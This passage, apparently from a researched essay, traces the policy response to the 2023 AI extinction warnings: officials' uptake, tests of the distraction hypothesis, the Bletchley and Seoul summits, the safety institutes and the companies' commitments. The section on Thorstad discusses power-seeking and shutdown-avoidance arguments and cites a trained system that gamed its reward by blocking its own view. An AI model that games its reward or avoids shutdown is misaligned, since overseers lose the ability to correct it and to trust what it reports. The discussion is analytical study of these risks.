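Officials were discussing AI risks with the same company heads before the statement came out. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Microsoft and Google in Washington, and President Biden dropped in. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The list includes neither extinction nor the pause that the March letter had called for six weeks earlier. Officials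 asked the companies to make sure their products were safe before release and to follow guidance the administration had already written.

The British government used stronger language. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The meeting took place six days before the extinction statement appeared, so its publication cannot have prompted this wording. The three company heads may have introduced the phrase, but British officials may equally have done so, since ministers had written about the long-term risks of advanced AI in 2021.

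António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded to the statement on 12 June at a press conference about disinformation and hate speech online. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". This went slightly further than the statement, which said that both risks deserved priority but not that they were equally large. Guterres said the world must take the warnings seriously, then added that new forms of AI "must not distract us" from the harm that digital technology was already doing.

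A reporter mentioned the statement and asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. Guterres said he would set up a high-level advisory body, which he later did. He also liked the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but said that only member states could create one. Altman had been promoting a similar idea and had recently attended a meeting of senior UN managers. The statement gave the reporter a reason to ask, but it did not propose an agency, so Altman is a more likely source of that idea.

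### Von der Leyen's speech as a worked example

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She said the window for guiding the technology responsibly was narrowing, then set out what Europe should do. This is a very clear case of official uptake, so it is a good one for trying out the five questions for tracing a warning's influence.

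She quoted the warning word for word and said where it came from. Whether any action followed depends on which of her three main proposals one looks at.

| Proposal in the speech | Was it new since 30 May? | Did it bind anyone or cost money? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the AI Act soon | No, the Commission had proposed the law in 2021 | Yes, once it became law | Her own promise of AI legislation when she sought office in 2019 |
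| Create a global scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change | She presented it as a new idea | No, it was a suggestion to other governments | International talks on AI that the G7 had already begun |
| Open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups | Yes, she announced it that day | Yes, it used publicly funded machines | The wish to help European firms compete |

EU negotiators were already well advanced on the AI Act, and Mangin noted in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that their next round of talks was due on 2 October. The extinction statement cannot have produced the law, although it may have helped von der Leyen argue for finishing it quickly.

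The supercomputer plan was new and used public resources, but its purpose was to help more companies train AI models. Someone worried about extinction might support it as a way to develop safer systems in Europe. It is still an odd response to a warning about the dangers of AI, and von der Leyen justified it by citing Europe's lead in supercomputing.

The statement probably did have some influence on the proposal for a scientific panel, which cost nothing at the time. A group of experts had warned of a danger that governments did not understand well, and a body to assess the evidence is a natural response. Von der Leyen wanted the panel to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks.

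The people behind the warning had access to policymakers, but it is unclear whether they helped with the policy. The center timed its statement to coincide with a meeting of US and EU officials in Sweden, and the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, arranged to see Altman in June to discuss how OpenAI would comply with the AI Act. Access to a commissioner does not show that anyone shaped the president's speech. Von der Leyen most likely used the sentence to add urgency to a programme that mostly existed already.

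### What the signatories did next

The companies kept developing new models. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model that summer, during the six months in which the March signatories had wanted a halt. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December. OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-5 until August 2025, but it sold a series of improved systems in the meantime. In July 2023 Musk, who had signed the call for a pause less than four months earlier, announced his own AI company, xAI.

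Critics saw a contradiction in the warnings. On the day of the May statement, Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, so people who find it that worrying could "put the brakes on". The linguist Emily Bender accused the companies of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract the public from the harm they were already doing.

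Hinton offered the companies' best defence. A firm that stops alone gives up its influence and prevents nothing, because its rivals carry on, so a company head can sincerely fear the race while still competing. If that is the whole explanation, though, company heads should welcome rules that bind all their competitors equally. The AI Act was such a rule, at least within Europe, but in the same month that he signed the statement, Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the EU because he thought the draft went too far. He soon softened the threat, and he may have had good objections to that particular law.

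Tegmark did not think another letter would help. He told Albergotti in September that campaigners had already said exactly what they wanted and that politicians now had to act. He was looking ahead to the AI summit that the British government had scheduled for November.

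## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

Some of the harshest critics of the 2023 warnings also wanted governments to regulate AI. They feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, faked images and the exploitation of workers. Political scientists now call this claim the distraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is causal, so it can be tested, but many of the people who argued about it in 2023 offered no evidence.

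### The objection and Price's reply

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. Four of the paper's authors rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms". They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and polluting the information people rely on, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

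Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's language. They argued that describing software as a powerful mind makes the machine seem responsible for what happens, when the responsibility belongs to the company that built it. Their claim that the letter addressed "none" of the present harms was too strong, because it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and called for watermarks and legal liability. They agreed with some of those requests, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

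*Nature* took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre where Belfield worked, made that editorial his main target in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose crew of seven died in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

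Price suggests that, with eight billion lives at stake, a very crude upper limit on acceptable extinction risk is about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Anyone who wants to dismiss the extinction risk therefore has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to do that. He also considers the objection that his rule would let people block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that some of the field's leading scientists are raising the alarm.

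Price makes a good case for investigating the risk, but his rule doesn't determine how much of a limited budget should go to that investigation. The rule also doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because extinction risk could deserve serious study even if public warnings about it drew attention away from other work. Price replies that governments should handle both kinds of risk together, partly because early decisions about a technology limit later ones.

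### Who gains from talk of extinction

*Nature*'s editors also suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps AI companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways critics think companies benefit from the warnings. The warnings make their products sound powerful, which helps with publicity and recruitment. Company heads can tell politicians that only they understand the danger. Heavy rules for the most advanced systems may keep smaller competitors out, and disputes about copyright, privacy and surveillance get less notice. News organisations benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers. The paper adds that academics who warn about extinction in good faith may unintentionally help the companies.

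In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI companies use warnings of existential risk as a strategy. He compares them with cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking up future dangers, which makes present harms look small and their own companies look indispensable.

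His evidence is circumstantial. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. But the heads of the leading labs rejected that letter, which is odd if the letter was part of their strategy. The extinction statement fits his theory better, since they signed it and gave up nothing by doing so.

Kayser-Bril also says that official documents, including one from the US government in 2016, never used to list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But American officials considered the possibility of machines beyond human control that year, and British ministers took up long-term risks in 2021, well before company heads signed any such warning. His best example is von der Leyen, who praised voluntary rules designed by American companies seconds after quoting the extinction statement. But in the same speech she asked legislators to adopt the AI Act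 soon, a law he says the companies feared.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that company heads saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan. That is plausible, but a company can profit from a warning that its head sincerely believes, and the profit is not evidence for or against the warning.

### What people worry about after reading the warnings

The distraction hypothesis combines several claims. Extinction warnings might make people worry less about present harms, push those harms out of the news, divert research money or use up regulators' time. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning could take up a minister's time without changing how much the public worries about present harms.

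The best evidence concerns individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

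Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

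- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale participants used. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a result with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as reliable.

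| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
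| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, their effects on concern about those risks should be negative, and only one is. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found a slight change in the opposite direction. One of the positive results was statistically significant in the first study, where reading about extinction made people more worried about immediate risks, but it also weakened when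 the researchers repeated the test.

In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Price's argument depends on extinction being far worse than anything else on the list, and these respondents either disagreed or did not take the scenario literally.

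This is good evidence against the idea that reading a few alarming headlines makes people care noticeably less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage. It also provides little evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every risk 9 out of 10, while a regulator with ten staff has to choose which problems to work on.

The Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, has tested which messages about AI people find most compelling when they have to choose. The group wants public pressure for rules on AI, partly because its staff believe the technology could cause human extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages covered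 six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The group also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite both 2023 warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

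The campaigners had reason to welcome this result because it supports the strategy they recommend, which is to build demand for regulation by talking about jobs and children. They also wrote the messages, and with only three per theme, a single weak one could change the ranking. They found that one unpopular message about an AI therapist had lowered the mental-health score. The method shows only which messages people prefer, so extinction could come last and still worry many respondents. Even so, it is hard to see how a theme that so few people find compelling could have distracted the public from jobs and children. The campaigners in effect propose the reverse of what Gebru and colleagues feared, since they would use concern about present harms to win support for measures against catastrophe.

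### Newspapers, parliaments and committees

News coverage is a fairer test of whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms, because an opinion page has limited space. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics divided up the pieces and classified each by its main argument: 31 concerned a concrete, short-term risk, 11 a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, and 32 no risk.

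The number of pieces on short-term risks rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while the number on long-term risks rose only modestly. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks, though computer scientists wrote 13 of the short-term pieces. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists wrote most of the long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

The sample is small, and only one person classified each piece. One of the researchers had co-written an opinion article in the sample whose Swedish title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a colleague classified that article. If anything, her view makes the result more convincing, because the team found little sign of the problem she had complained about.

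*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers news media around the world and classifies 1,647 items, about 3.5% of the total, as existential risk. This small share makes it difficult to argue that the subject dominates the news. The coverage may still be influential, because one front-page story about extinction may reach more people than fifty about biased software.

Parliaments have talked more about AI, and especially about one of its present harms, its effects on work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used language models to sort about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The share of speeches that dealt with AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70%. Within those speeches, the share about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so the share of all speeches that dealt with AI's effects on work roughly tripled.

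Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so they cannot show whether work would have received even more attention without the warnings. They did find that 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work were about promoting and investing in the technology, while 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it and only 2.3% were about compensating workers. Enthusiasm for AI may therefore distract politicians from harm to workers more than warnings about extinction do.

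In the US, state officials seem to have almost completely ignored the gravest warnings. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Of the research papers, 48% discussed AI that conflicts with human goals or pursues its own, but none of the state reports did. Misinformation, a present harm, appeared about as often in the reports (44%) as in the relevant papers (46%).

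The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with dangers related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with issues such as bias and misinformation. This division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but presidents and prime ministers have limited time for meetings about AI.

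### Money and policy staff

Critics noticed early on that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wealthy supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that Elon Musk's foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a cryptocurrency gift to the institute of over $600 million, more than a hundred times Musk's contribution, which Politico reported in 2024.

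Organisations that work on present harms have far smaller grants. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for Gebru's research institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Both groups received more money per year from Ford after the extinction statement than before it. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects, but did not say how soon they would spend it.

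These figures show a large funding gap between the two causes, but no sign that the better-funded one took money from the other. That would have happened only if donors who fear extinction would otherwise have paid for research on bias, and many probably would not have. The figures cover only a couple of years and a few organisations, and foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a slower shift could have gone unnoticed.

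Money can also buy access to lawmakers. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that people worried about extinction have been better organised than other researchers, and better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. They cite an October 2023 Politico investigation, headlined "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", about the policy work of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

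Extinction warnings may be most likely to draw attention away from present harms through advisers in congressional offices, because a few well-placed advisers can change what an office works on without the public noticing. Their presence shows only that they had the opportunity. A proper test would compare hearings, draft bills and staff hours in those offices before and after the advisers arrived with those in similar offices that had none. The record of Congress as a whole gives little support to the critics' claim of distraction, since in the second half of 2023 members introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy technology and interference in elections.

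### The argument premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the distraction argument formally and checks each part. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. In the paper's version, the argument starts from four supposed effects of talking about extinction and adds the premise that these effects distract people from present harms.

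Swoboda and colleagues first address the claim that the warnings increase hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. They accept that company heads are prominent in policy debates. But executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, were prominent too, and they usually played risks down.

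Those who dispute the claim that companies steer public discussion towards the future cite two examples. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example is decisive, because a company can apologise for a current product, keep its staff quiet and still prefer to talk in public about distant dangers.

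The last of the four supposed effects is that politicians write laws for future AI and neglect present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite two counterexamples. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the premise that attention to extinction risk must come at the expense of present harms, because attention is not always fixed. A warning about extinction may lead people to take an interest in AI's other problems, and some rules help with both. Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same point about audits and oversight in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in *TIME*. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, argues that work on present concerns could also help to prevent long-term disasters. Swoboda and colleagues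 concede that there are real trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so someone has to decide how much of the budget it gets. They still conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

That verdict is fair for the argument as they state it, but they make the critics' task harder than necessary by grouping four effects together when a single one could cause a distraction. A critic could drop the claims about investment and public opinion and still argue that advisers have too much influence on one committee. Several of their replies also amount to saying that nobody has shown a causal link, which leaves the question open.

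Warnings could also narrow the range of solutions that governments consider, even if present harms stay on the agenda. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who fear extinction favour centralised control, while enthusiasts for rapid progress reject regulation. Some critics of present harms, they add, see the problems as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. On this account, people who complain of distraction also have a preferred story. The study covered only one text from each camp, so its conclusions are tentative.

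### Whether the philosophical case is strong enough

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that governments and donors have taken more interest in extinction risk than the arguments for that risk justify. He examines Hinton's argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, that capable systems will seek control because control helps with almost any goal.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that a system with those goals would therefore try to get power by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that power-seeking would lead to extinction has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

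Supporters often point to training accidents. In one case, a system rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. Thorstad replies that such cases mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

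He also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will choose to be switched off. But if those values are shuffled among the outcomes, most shuffles give the highest value to an outcome that requires staying on, because being switched off is a single outcome and staying on leads to several. Turner and colleagues infer that most agents would tend to avoid being switched off.

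Thorstad answers that we cannot work out which set of values training will produce by counting the possible sets. He imagines adding to the agent's options a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting method, we should expect most agents to choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they would not, because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

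This is a strong objection to the claim that power-seeking follows almost automatically from having goals. The evidence about language models is weaker, because what a chatbot says it would do may differ from what an agent does when it has tools and a task to finish. An agent can also do serious damage without aiming to take over the world.

Thorstad says that "unprecedented" international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and cites the British summit, the $600 million gift and a bill in California. Price would set a lower standard, since he thinks a small but real chance justifies taking the danger seriously. How much they disagree depends on what a government proposes to do. A modest chance of disaster could justify paying for research or testing models, while a long halt to AI development would need a much stronger case. Some risks also do not depend on AI seeking power,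 including a terrorist's use of AI to design a virus and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

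## Summits, safety institutes and company commitments, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 British ministers thought it was too early to regulate large language models, writing in a white paper that doing so "would risk stifling innovation". They then promised £100 million to a taskforce meant to build Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of AI. By November the government had hosted a summit about catastrophic risks from AI and turned the taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute.

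### How Britain came to host a summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a summit to a House of Lords committee that, five years before the 2023 summit, proposed a global meeting in London on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. Nothing came of the proposal until Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023. Drawing on a journalist's later account, Ritchie and colleagues write that the three company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The joint statement from the meeting, which EM360Tech quoted, described the UK as "well-placed to lead the international discussion" on safeguards. In June Sunak announced the summit, saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

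Sunak also made safety the taskforce's main purpose and appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as its new head. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down" the race to build general AI. Another entrepreneur, Matt Clifford, led the preparations for the summit.

The hardest diplomatic question was whether to invite China. Some Conservative politicians objected, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China. A Chinese delegation attended.

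Shortly before the summit, Sunak complained that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He then said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called this inaction and wanted binding rules. Kyle became the responsible minister in 2024, but a year later Labour had not passed such a law.

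### The Security Council, the G7 and the White House

Britain held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and used it to arrange the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the meeting as one of the signature events of the presidency. According to the verbatim record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He again supported a new UN body for AI and said the advisory board he had announced in June would report on the options by the end of the year.

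Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors" and should learn to test AI systems themselves. He said there were no agreed standards for such tests, so companies knew far more than the officials who might regulate them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement, said both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He suggested the Council set up a working group.

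Governments wanted different things. China's ambassador said humanity must be able "to press the pause button at critical moments", but also accused certain developed countries of obstructing others' technological progress. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced computing chips nine months earlier. The American representative described voluntary guidelines and said no state should use AI to censor or repress people. Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly was a better place for the discussion because every country sits in it. Mozambique proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. This cautious approach would not resolve the evidence dilemma, because a treaty takes years to negotiate.

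At this meeting Japan's minister also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies had launched that spring to discuss generative AI. In a voluntary code of conduct published in October, the G7 asked developers of advanced AI to assess and reduce the risks of their systems.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. Ritchie and colleagues explain that it legally required companies training systems more advanced than any then in existence to report the training and their safety tests to the US government. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and American leadership in AI. Because the reporting requirement applied only to systems that did not yet exist, it gave officials advance notice of new models while placing little immediate burden on anyone. It did not require a company to stop if the tests went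 badly, and President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories included the US, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

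The Bletchley Declaration defined "frontier" AI as the most capable general-purpose models, along with narrower systems that could do similar harm. It said the danger could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. It saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction or existential risk, although Sunak and the company heads had referred to existential risk in May.

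The declaration calls the broader harms it lists, from bias to deceptive content, "critically important" too. The signatories welcomed existing international bodies' work on these harms, but for frontier risks they drew up an agenda and planned more summits.

Governments could sign the declaration without changing any law or budget. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build up the scientific evidence, develop their "respective" policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, usually where a firmer text would have imposed a duty. The signatories wrote that companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The agreement was valuable mainly because rival states accepted one description of the danger, including loss of control, and arranged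 to continue their talks. They also commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Cooperation on the second day was more practical and excluded China. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, ten countries and the EU backed joint work on testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

### The safety institutes

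Ministers had modelled the British taskforce on the one that managed Covid-19 vaccines, so that it could hire and spend faster than an ordinary government office. It became the AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since 2025), whose job was to test advanced systems and "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". It had £100 million, far more than its American and EU counterparts, and recruited from the leading AI companies. Clark said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as quickly as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it access to a model.

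The US government announced its own institute for evaluating the most advanced models at the summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Neither institute could block a release, and both relied on companies to share models voluntarily, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they examined. The institutes did begin to close the knowledge gap that Clark had described to the Security Council, and other countries later founded their own institutes.

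### What the scientists asked for

Many researchers thought these steps far too small. In October 2023, 25 of them circulated a much more detailed programme, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal *Science* published on 20 May 2024, a day before the next summit opened in Seoul. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The estimate counts papers rather than money, so it can't be used to calculate how much spending would have to rise to reach a third. They chose that share as a judgement about what the stakes deserve and did not derive it from the cost of particular projects.

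The researchers based their case for urgency on growth rates. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computation behind the best models grows about tenfold a year, or about a thousandfold in the three years it could take to pass a law. The trends might not continue, so they wanted strict rules that would take effect automatically, but only if AI reached certain capabilities.

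They also wanted to move the burden of proof to developers. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear under slightly different conditions. They therefore proposed that developers produce a safety case, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. A safety case uses evidence and falsifiable claims to make a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. People who disagree about how powerful AI will become could still support this proposal, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

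Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to give outside auditors full access to models from the start of development and to hold companies liable for foreseeable harm. They also wanted governments to be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development. Biden's order, which required companies to report on their own tests, fell well short of these proposals. Until laws were ready, the group said, companies should make detailed "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if their models showed particular dangerous abilities.

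The group included several professors from Chinese universities, and some of the same people met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the dialogues as a way to build scientific consensus on extreme risks. At a meeting in Beijing, participants had proposed red lines that would bar developers from building AI that could copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

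The statement from their Venice meeting in September 2024 went further into what governments should do. Its signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could bring catastrophe for all of humanity, possibly "at any time". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, reported three proposals:

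- National authorities would respond to AI incidents and cooperate with one another. In time, an international body would make sure that states registered models and set tripwires, meaning warning signs that call for action.
- Developers would have to give assurances that their models did not cross the red lines.
- Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research into ways of checking such promises.

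The third proposal deals with verifying compliance, the problem that made the 2023 pause hard to agree on. Chinese and American companies can hardly accept the same limit if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted together. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policies, sets out a procedure for each company:

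1. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company took precautions. Anthropic, for instance, used the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain and use CBRN weapons.
2. It tests its models against these thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. It applies safeguards to keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves.
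4. It goes on developing or releasing the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough.
5. If no safeguard can achieve that, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Before the following summit, in France in February 2025, each company was also to publish a framework explaining how it would do this. It could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

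In 2023 the heads of several of these companies had rejected an immediate pause. They now accepted a conditional one, which was much easier to sign because each company would choose the condition, run the tests and judge the result. The text suggests consulting home governments about thresholds but provides no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries at the Seoul summit promised in a ministerial statement to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the US and the EU among the signatories but not China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

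### How many companies complied

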